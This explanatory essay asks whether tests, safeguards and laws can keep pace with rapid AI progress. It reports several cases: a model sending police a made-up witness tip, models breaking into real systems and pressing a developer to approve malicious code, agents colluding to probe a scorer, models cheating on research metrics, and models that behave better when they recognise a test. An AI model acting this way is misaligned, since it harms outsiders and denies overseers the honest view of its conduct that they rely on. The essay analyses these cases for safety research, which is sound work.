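On July 18, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement about a real unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the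 page contained no description.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip Claude had submitted in its test logs on September 28. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did little damage because, through luck rather than any Anthropic safeguard, the tip had gone to spam and no investigator had received it.

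Detection took up nearly nine-tenths of the delay, although the evidence had been in the company's logs since the first night. AI can shorten this step more than any other, because it is mostly reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which models had broken into outside systems. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time, at one minute per transcript, would have needed more than 75 years to review those 9.2 million.

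But a fast search finds only what people look for, and only where they look. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the AI also had internet access. The company came across that set in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a break-in from January. Detection therefore took about seven months, even though AI did much of the searching. The false police tip came to light nearly three weeks after Anthropic published the results of its larger search. A search for break-ins would not necessarily flag a false witness statement, and Anthropic considers the tip much less severe.

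Understanding a problem is harder to speed up. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on July 30 and published its assessment of the models' behaviour six weeks later, on September 9. AI can sort the transcripts and suggest explanations, but someone still has to judge whether an explanation is right. People can leave that judgment to AI only as far as they can trust it with safety work.

Deciding may be the hardest step to shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that speeding up technology is equivalent to slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. They imagine the last hundred years with the same technological change, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at ten times the speed, so that it would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have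 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

AI advisers could help by preparing options before a crisis or by summarising evidence that an official would need a week to read. But they can't shorten a legal notice period or give a committee more hours to meet. Some delay is also useful because it gives people time to hear objections and change their minds, so a decision made in a tenth of the time may be worse even if the advice is better.

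Developers can build and deploy a crude safeguard very quickly. After the police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Turning off access takes little engineering, but it stops useful tests, so a company will want to restore it. A more lasting repair takes longer. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, which requires training again and then gathering evidence that the change worked.

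A good safeguard can also make later responses almost instantaneous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspicious ones. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The slow steps are therefore finished before the next incident. This is the best way to reduce delays, but it works only for problems that resemble earlier ones. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that test deliberately gave Claude internet access.

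### Amdahl's law

Just as the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the pace of AI research, the slow steps of a response limit how fast the whole response can be. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that a 90-day safety review consists of 60 days of running tests and analysing results, followed by 30 days in which people read the findings, argue about them and decide. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, it takes six days, and the review takes 36. That is 2.5 times as fast, not ten. Even if the tests took no time at all, the last 30 days would remain, and at ten times today's pace software quality would grow more than fourfold during them.

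Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human code review became a new bottleneck. Staff also had more ideas, tools and simulations than they could pursue. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before the company adopts them. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review adds something, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

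Sceptics can fairly reply that the bottlenecks Amdahl's law describes slow dangerous progress as well as safety work. If new code has to wait for a human reviewer, so does the next model. But developers can choose to remove this bottleneck, unlike the physical limits on chip speed. Human review protects the product but also delays it, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to cut back on review whenever it becomes the slowest step. The bottlenecks most likely to disappear are therefore the ones that people can remove by checking less.

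### Cyber defence and vaccines

Keeping up with AI is easiest in cyber defence, because finding a flaw, writing a patch and distributing it are all largely digital tasks that AI can help with. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the company's Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in important software. In the first weeks it found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, more than people could have found in that time.

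AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find software vulnerabilities, so total response time now depends on deploying the patches. Anthropic wrote that cyber defence was now limited mainly by patching vulnerabilities fast enough, rather than by finding them. A hospital may have to test a patch against old equipment and schedule a shutdown before installing it, while an attacker doesn't have to follow these steps. Chan and colleagues also note that human procedures could slow defenders.

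Vaccines have far more steps that computers can't speed up, including regulatory review as well as trials and manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the announcement of the final trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Officials were already trying to move quickly because of the emergency, and faster vaccine design would not have shortened the wait.

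The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Faster growth in AI capabilities would leave less time between the first such model and the next, better one, while factories and clinics would work at much the same speed as before. The defence could therefore fall behind even if the threat spread no faster than it does today.

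### How long laws take

Lawmakers work on a scale of years. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI from a major economy, reached developers of general-purpose models in these steps:

- **April 2021:** The European Commission proposes the act. The draft contains no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT later made famous.
- **December 2023:** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text that includes such rules.
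- **August 2024:** The act enters into force.
- **August 2025:** The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, a few weeks after the Commission publishes a code of practice on how to meet them.
- **August 2026:** The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines, begin.
- **August 2027:** Models that were on the market before August 2025 have to comply.

The Commission took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement. At today's pace, software quality would double about 14 times in that time. The technology that most needed the rules also became prominent partway through the process, so legislators had to add it during the negotiations.

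California moved faster. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, began in the state senate in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The process took almost two years if one counts from February 2024, when the same senator introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The false police tip was probably too minor to count as a critical safety incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip and 81 days after Claude sent it. That would have met the 15-day deadline, because the deadline starts at discovery, so it does nothing to shorten detection, which took the longest in this case.

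Governments can sometimes respond faster than these timelines suggest. Legislators don't have to pass a new law for every new capability, because a law can impose general duties and let a regulator or developer update the details. Most of the delay then comes only once. Governments can also act within days under powers they already have, as the United States did when it ordered two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026. Both are reasons to prepare early. Chan and colleagues argue that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and would come too late if the work began only after the capabilities had arrived.

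### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The best-known argument that society has time comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They argue that methods may improve quickly but people and organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill, and they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, which would give institutions time to learn from failures.

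The argument is strong where harm depends on wide adoption. A model can't misdiagnose a million patients until hospitals use it, and a hospital can try it in one ward first. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning, even in its scenario of full recursive self-improvement. It notes that even with more intelligence, people would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use and couldn't hold elections earlier than a constitution allows, so for most people these delays would still set the pace of change.

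The argument that slow adoption gives people and institutions time to respond is much weaker for capabilities that developers use first themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that systems that automate AI research are used inside the companies that build them, where substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Such a company can adopt these systems without finding customers, rearranging a factory or getting a hospital board's approval. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in about 15 months, far faster than electricity spread. The break-ins and the false police tip happened during tests, and in each case a model affected outsiders who had not adopted it and did not know it was running.

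One reason given for waiting to respond no longer holds. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real*, published by the American think tank Brookings, said there was "still plenty of time" to align superintelligent AI because no evidence showed that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development largely by itself. There could still be plenty of time for other reasons, since AI systems are not yet superintelligent. But anyone who had planned a response around the 2025 premise about AI research would have lost a year of preparation.

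Narayanan and Kapoor have limited their own argument about slow adoption. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The two groups still disagreed about how likely very rapid progress was, but they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. This agreement is hard to reconcile with relying on slow adoption as protection against what happens inside a laboratory. It also strengthens the case for early detection, even for people who expect gradual change.

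Slow adoption can also make matters worse, because it delays defenders' use of safeguards. A criminal group can start using a new model to look for flaws in a water company's systems on the day it gets access, while the company may need months to approve a tool that would find those flaws first. If institutions change as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they will be slow to adopt protections as well as risky uses of AI.

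## Why tests and safeguards go out of date

A safeguard that is ready in time may not work for long, because developers build it for their current models and then rely on it for later ones. Suppose a safeguard takes three months to build and works until software quality has doubled twice since work on it began. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, it goes out of date after nine months, so developers can use it for six. At ten times that pace, it goes out of date after 27 days, about two months before it is ready.

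### How a working safeguard stops working

Some safeguards depend on what a model can't do. A company may guard a test network lightly because none of its models has ever found a way out of one. This protection ends when the company trains a model that can find a way out, and nobody gets an alert because the network itself hasn't changed.

People also give more capable models wider permissions, since a model that can act is more useful than one that can only advise. The engineer who had Claude repair Anthropic's crashing training jobs first had to give it access to the computers. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, gives the extreme example of an AI system buried deep underground with no network connection, which could do no harm but would also be useless.

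A restriction can go out of date even if the model doesn't improve, because running more copies of the model makes it more likely that at least one gets past. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 1% for ten copies and 70% for 1,200. If the copies can communicate, one success may let the others past too.

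Other safeguards depend on people noticing mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. MIRI argues that this method breaks down once people can't fully understand the solutions they are rating. Training then favours answers that look right, whether or not they are. Ratings can stay high while the errors get worse, so a developer watching the ratings would miss the failure.

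Better checking tools can delay this for some kinds of work. Mathematicians can trust a proof they can't follow if a computer has checked every step. But no program can certify that a business plan is honest, or that a new model has the aims its developers intended.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, think that success on weaker models cannot prove a method safe. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) distinguishes between the periods before and after an AI system becomes able to defeat people's efforts to stop it. People can learn from a failure in the first period but may not survive one in the second, so by then their methods have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

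*The Problem*, which MIRI wrote independently of the book, supplies the steps of the argument:

1. Developers make models behave acceptably by trial and error. They see a failure, change the training and try again.
2. Training shapes what a model does in situations that developers can set up. It gives them no way to put a particular goal into the model, or to check which goal is there.
3. Many different goals lead to the same good conduct while a model has no real chance of taking power.
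4. The first system that does have a real chance is therefore in a situation in which nobody has ever observed a model.
5. If the system fails there, people cannot correct it and try again.

MIRI compares testing such a system to watching someone play a board game, when they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. It uses the human taste for sweet and fatty food to show how a hidden difference in goals can come to light. While such food was scarce, this taste led people to eat well, just as a desire for good nutrition would have. The difference showed only after people invented junk food.

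This is a strong argument about evidence. If two goals lead to the same behavior in every test, running more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because a method that has to work the first time might still work. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and a figure that high also requires the premise that training rarely produces the intended goals. MIRI supports this premise mainly with the analogy to evolution and the observation that nobody understands the inner workings of current models well. Both are reasons for serious doubt, but they aren't enough to calculate a probability.

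In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn how from earlier experiments and failures. His argument is most convincing if progress is continuous. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, the first system able to defeat its developers would closely resemble its predecessor, which they would have spent months studying. Models would also start trying to deceive people before they were good at it, so the early attempts would be clumsy and easy to survive.

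Steady growth in ability does not guarantee a steady change in conduct, though. A prisoner's chance of escaping may improve a little every night, while the guards see perfect behaviour until the night he escapes. MIRI points out that lying low until an opportunity comes is an obvious strategy, even for people of ordinary intelligence. However, MIRI also writes that the first AI systems to plot and deceive are relatively bad at it, and complains that observers then dismiss the behaviour as harmless. If MIRI is right, people do get a chance to learn from clumsy deception before they face skilled deception, but they may ignore it or have too little time to learn much.

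### How big the steps are

How much developers learn from a rehearsal depends on how much capability increases between model generations. Suppose a safeguard has a warning range, which begins at the capability level where the safeguard starts to fail in ways people notice and can fix, and ends where a failure could not be fixed. A developer gets a warning if its next model lands inside the range, but not if the model jumps over it. The table assumes that the range is two doublings of software quality wide and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

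| Pace of progress | Time between models | Doublings per model | Models that land in the range | Time spent in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 0.67 | 3 | 9 months |
| Ten times today's | 3 months | 6.7 | usually none (30% chance of one) | 27 days |
| Ten times today's | 9 days | 0.67 | 3 | 27 days |

At today's pace, Christiano's reply is strong, because developers see three models fail in survivable ways and have nine months to learn from them. If progress speeds up tenfold and models still come out every three months, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that no survivable failures will come before the first serious one. Releasing models more often would let developers see survivable failures first, but they would have only nine days to learn from each, far less than it takes to retrain a frontier model.

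Nobody knows how wide the warning range is. It could be narrower for a model that hides its aims well, and wider for problems such as software bugs, which a model has no reason to conceal. The table shows why the dispute about the first critical try is partly about speed. People who expect slow progress and people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept the same logic and still disagree about how much weight to give today's successes.

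The steps also look larger from outside a company than from inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment in which METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Someone who plots only public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. When the company's unreleased models are included, that jump is part of a faster overall rise. A developer can test those intermediate versions, but a regulator or a hospital usually sees only the released models. The reply that progress is continuous is therefore more reassuring for developers than for everyone else.

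### Tests that run out of hard questions

To know how big a step was, people have to measure it, and the best models have outgrown many of the tests. METR's time horizons are the clearest case because METR has explained its own difficulties in detail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

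Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is h, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so p is one half when t equals h. To estimate h, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, h could be almost any length beyond that of the longest tasks.

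The first time horizons came from tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 test tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In early April, the journalist Timothy Lee warned that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). On May 8, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

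METR had put the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Going by these figures, the change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could have been anything from no improvement to more than a fourfold one. People therefore could not tell from the field's best-known test whether Opus 4.6 was similar enough to prepare them for Mythos Preview, or whether the new model was much more capable.

Even the 12-hour estimate depended on choices that could reasonably have been different. When METR recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours despite the better assumed performance, because removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. The human times also contain errors. About four-fifths of individual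 human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

These problems affect the overall trend less than the time horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in human times as large as the normal spread between people could shift individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can still use the trend, but a developer deciding whether a safeguard still suits a particular model needs that model's time horizon, which is less reliable.

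Equal steps on the chart also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the AI systems, and difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who expected the second increase to be as easy as the first would have underestimated the gain in ability it required.

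METR has since built longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them to obtain the 27-hour figure for the best public model. Each extension of the test costs more than the last, because METR normally pays skilled people to do the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 600 hours in the spring of 2028. A single attempt at a task that long would take one person about 3.6 months of full-time work, by which time the time horizon would have doubled again. METR can ask researchers to estimate a task's length instead, but about a fifth of those estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

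AI systems can't yet take over designing new tests. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models learn best where a computer can check their answers, so their capabilities may grow fastest in the areas where testers can score them. Tests of that kind reveal less about other capabilities.

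Sceptics can fairly reply that tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of capabilities. If a model is less useful in practice than in tests, it may also be less dangerous, and old safeguards may last longer than the scores suggest. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict what a system will do in the world. Tests can err in either direction, but underrating a model is more serious because the developer may release it without safeguards, whereas overrating it wastes some effort on them.

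### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test of its conduct and act accordingly. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the one from a test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Developers now test far more capable models.

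Developers report signs that models can tell when they are being tested in their system cards, the documents released with a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations set up by an automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that correspond to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. By February 2026, the problem could stop an outside evaluation. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator Apollo Research didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

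The effect on a test result is easy to work out. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − a) · m

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in the tests it doesn't recognise, but recognises four-fifths of them, testers will measure 2%, which looks like a fourfold improvement in alignment. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so a test of conduct can go out of date even if its questions are still just as hard.

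*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted. The share of tests in which it took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement was probably real, but nobody can say how much.

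In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both compared the conduct of several Claude models and found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Better training would carry over into real use, but good behaviour caused by awareness of a test would not. If two well-informed organisations disagree about the cause, a good result in such a test is weak support for relaxing a safeguard.

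Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, comparing test results with records of real use, or examining a model's internal workings, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Records of real use are the most convincing of these because they show how the model behaves with real users. But developers can collect them only after people have started using the model, and the records contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that testers worry about most.

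### What the testers believed about their tests

Three sets of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 show that people can also be wrong about the conditions of a test.

OpenAI wrongly believed that its 1,200 agents were isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them joined in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted several days. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that by working together the agents could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. Testing the same model one agent at a time would have given a developer little warning of this.

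In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had connected it to the internet, so the systems it attacked were real. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence of this and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal anything. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, which is the usual worry, or worse because it thinks the damage is imaginary. Testers therefore can't assume that its real conduct will be worse than what they see.

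AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, but misjudged how the model would behave. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, including a software developer whom it pressed to approve malicious code. As in the four break-ins, the model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released versions, so the rate of about one run in five is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

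In all these mistakes, the testers overestimated how contained their tests were or how well the models would behave. One would expect this pattern if developers underestimate the difficulty of control, but incidents can't establish that they do, because the opposite mistake rarely causes an incident. If a tester wrongly believes that a model has internet access, nothing happens and nobody writes a report. The number of independent mistakes is also small, because all four break-ins happened in tests from a single partner. The incidents are better evidence of how long a mistake can last, since Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in.

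These incidents also tested the continuity reply and partly supported it. The failures were visible and people survived them, as Christiano's side expects of a rehearsal. But a rehearsal also has to lead to fixes. Anthropic attributed the break-ins and the events in AISI's test partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had identified both faults in the system cards for earlier models, but had not removed them by the time more capable models could do more damage.

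AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Like Anthropic's suspension of live access, this protects outsiders. But testers can't see how a model would use the internet without giving it access, and the model may recognise an artificial network as a test more easily than the real internet.

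## Whether AI systems can do the safety work in time

Faster AI progress would leave less time to build safeguards, but it would also supply far more AI labor to build them. If AI systems can do the work of millions of people on making models more capable, they might do as much for alignment research, and safety work could then speed up along with capabilities. This is the main reply to the claim that efforts to control AI will fall behind, and Anthropic has begun to test it.

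### The plan, one generation at a time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it. They work at AISI, which also tested Claude Mythos 5. The plan has these steps:

1. People build AI agents that can do practical alignment research, such as running experiments and looking for ways to make a model misbehave. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
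2. People choose the research questions and the measures of success. Many copies of the agents propose ways to align the next model, try them out and report the results.
3. People combine the results into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming.
4. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the next model to work, including on alignment research for the model after it.
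5. With each generation, people hand over more of the work. Eventually the agents choose the questions, invent the measures and write most of the assessment, while people review it much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

Under this plan, each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable one, so nobody has to align a superintelligent system from scratch. The plan therefore depends on small steps in capability, as does Christiano's argument about learning from early failures. Each generation passes on its methods, code, training data and measures of success, along with any mistakes in them.

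### The weak-to-strong experiment

People will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate this problem by letting a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task with only those labels for guidance. The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

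Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, though both were tiny by current standards. The models' task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in an isolated workspace. It sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a score, and shared its findings with the other agents on a forum.

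Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people work perhaps a hundred hours in a week and these two were tuning existing methods. But a developer can buy another 800 agent hours far more easily than it can hire another expert.

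People still chose the problem, prepared the data and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different starting direction. When they didn't, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and scored lower.

The results transferred unevenly. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly and a better version might work. Even so, finding a method in five days on small models saves little time if people then need months to make it work on a large one.

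The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single predicted answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to train the same model from many random starting points and keep the version that scored highest by luck. When the researchers blocked some tricks, the agents found others. The researchers could recognise this as cheating because they knew the right answers and what a fair solution would involve, but much alignment research has no known answers to check against.

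### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each fault, the agents' top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

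Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for each, usually within a working day. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a trial that came much closer to the plan, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one brought the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

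This is the best evidence so far that one generation of models can help to align the next, but the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast and new models still came out every three months, each would score about 30 points higher than the last. Nobody has shown that a model can align a successor that far ahead of it.

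Some of the gains may also have come with losses in the models' other abilities. In the ten main runs, the check for such side effects could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Results that no one can score

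Agents in both experiments could improve by trial and error because they could use a numerical score to see whether they were succeeding. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important judgments in alignment research have no such score. For example, a researcher may have to decide whether a model's good results on an honesty test are evidence of how it will behave once it has real power. Nobody can test this safely by giving a suspect model that power and observing what it does.

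Training agents to win approval on such questions favours work that looks right, even if the agents have no hostile intent, as MIRI argues about human ratings in general. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test" and so reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. A reviewer could check the whole experimental design and overlook the file name.

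People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually correct. Suppose ten experiments each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Agents that share the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so more papers from them would not reduce this risk.

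Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often such errors occur. Human research contains these errors too, and science usually corrects them later. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer will deploy a misaligned model before that happens. They see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on research tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. It is unclear how well either works on the hardest judgments, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

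### Cheating that spreads and faults that last

A plan that uses thousands of agents also has to deal with what they learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

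Catching the cheat was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment where the record did not mark any work as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But a later warning may not undo the damage from one wrong approval. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

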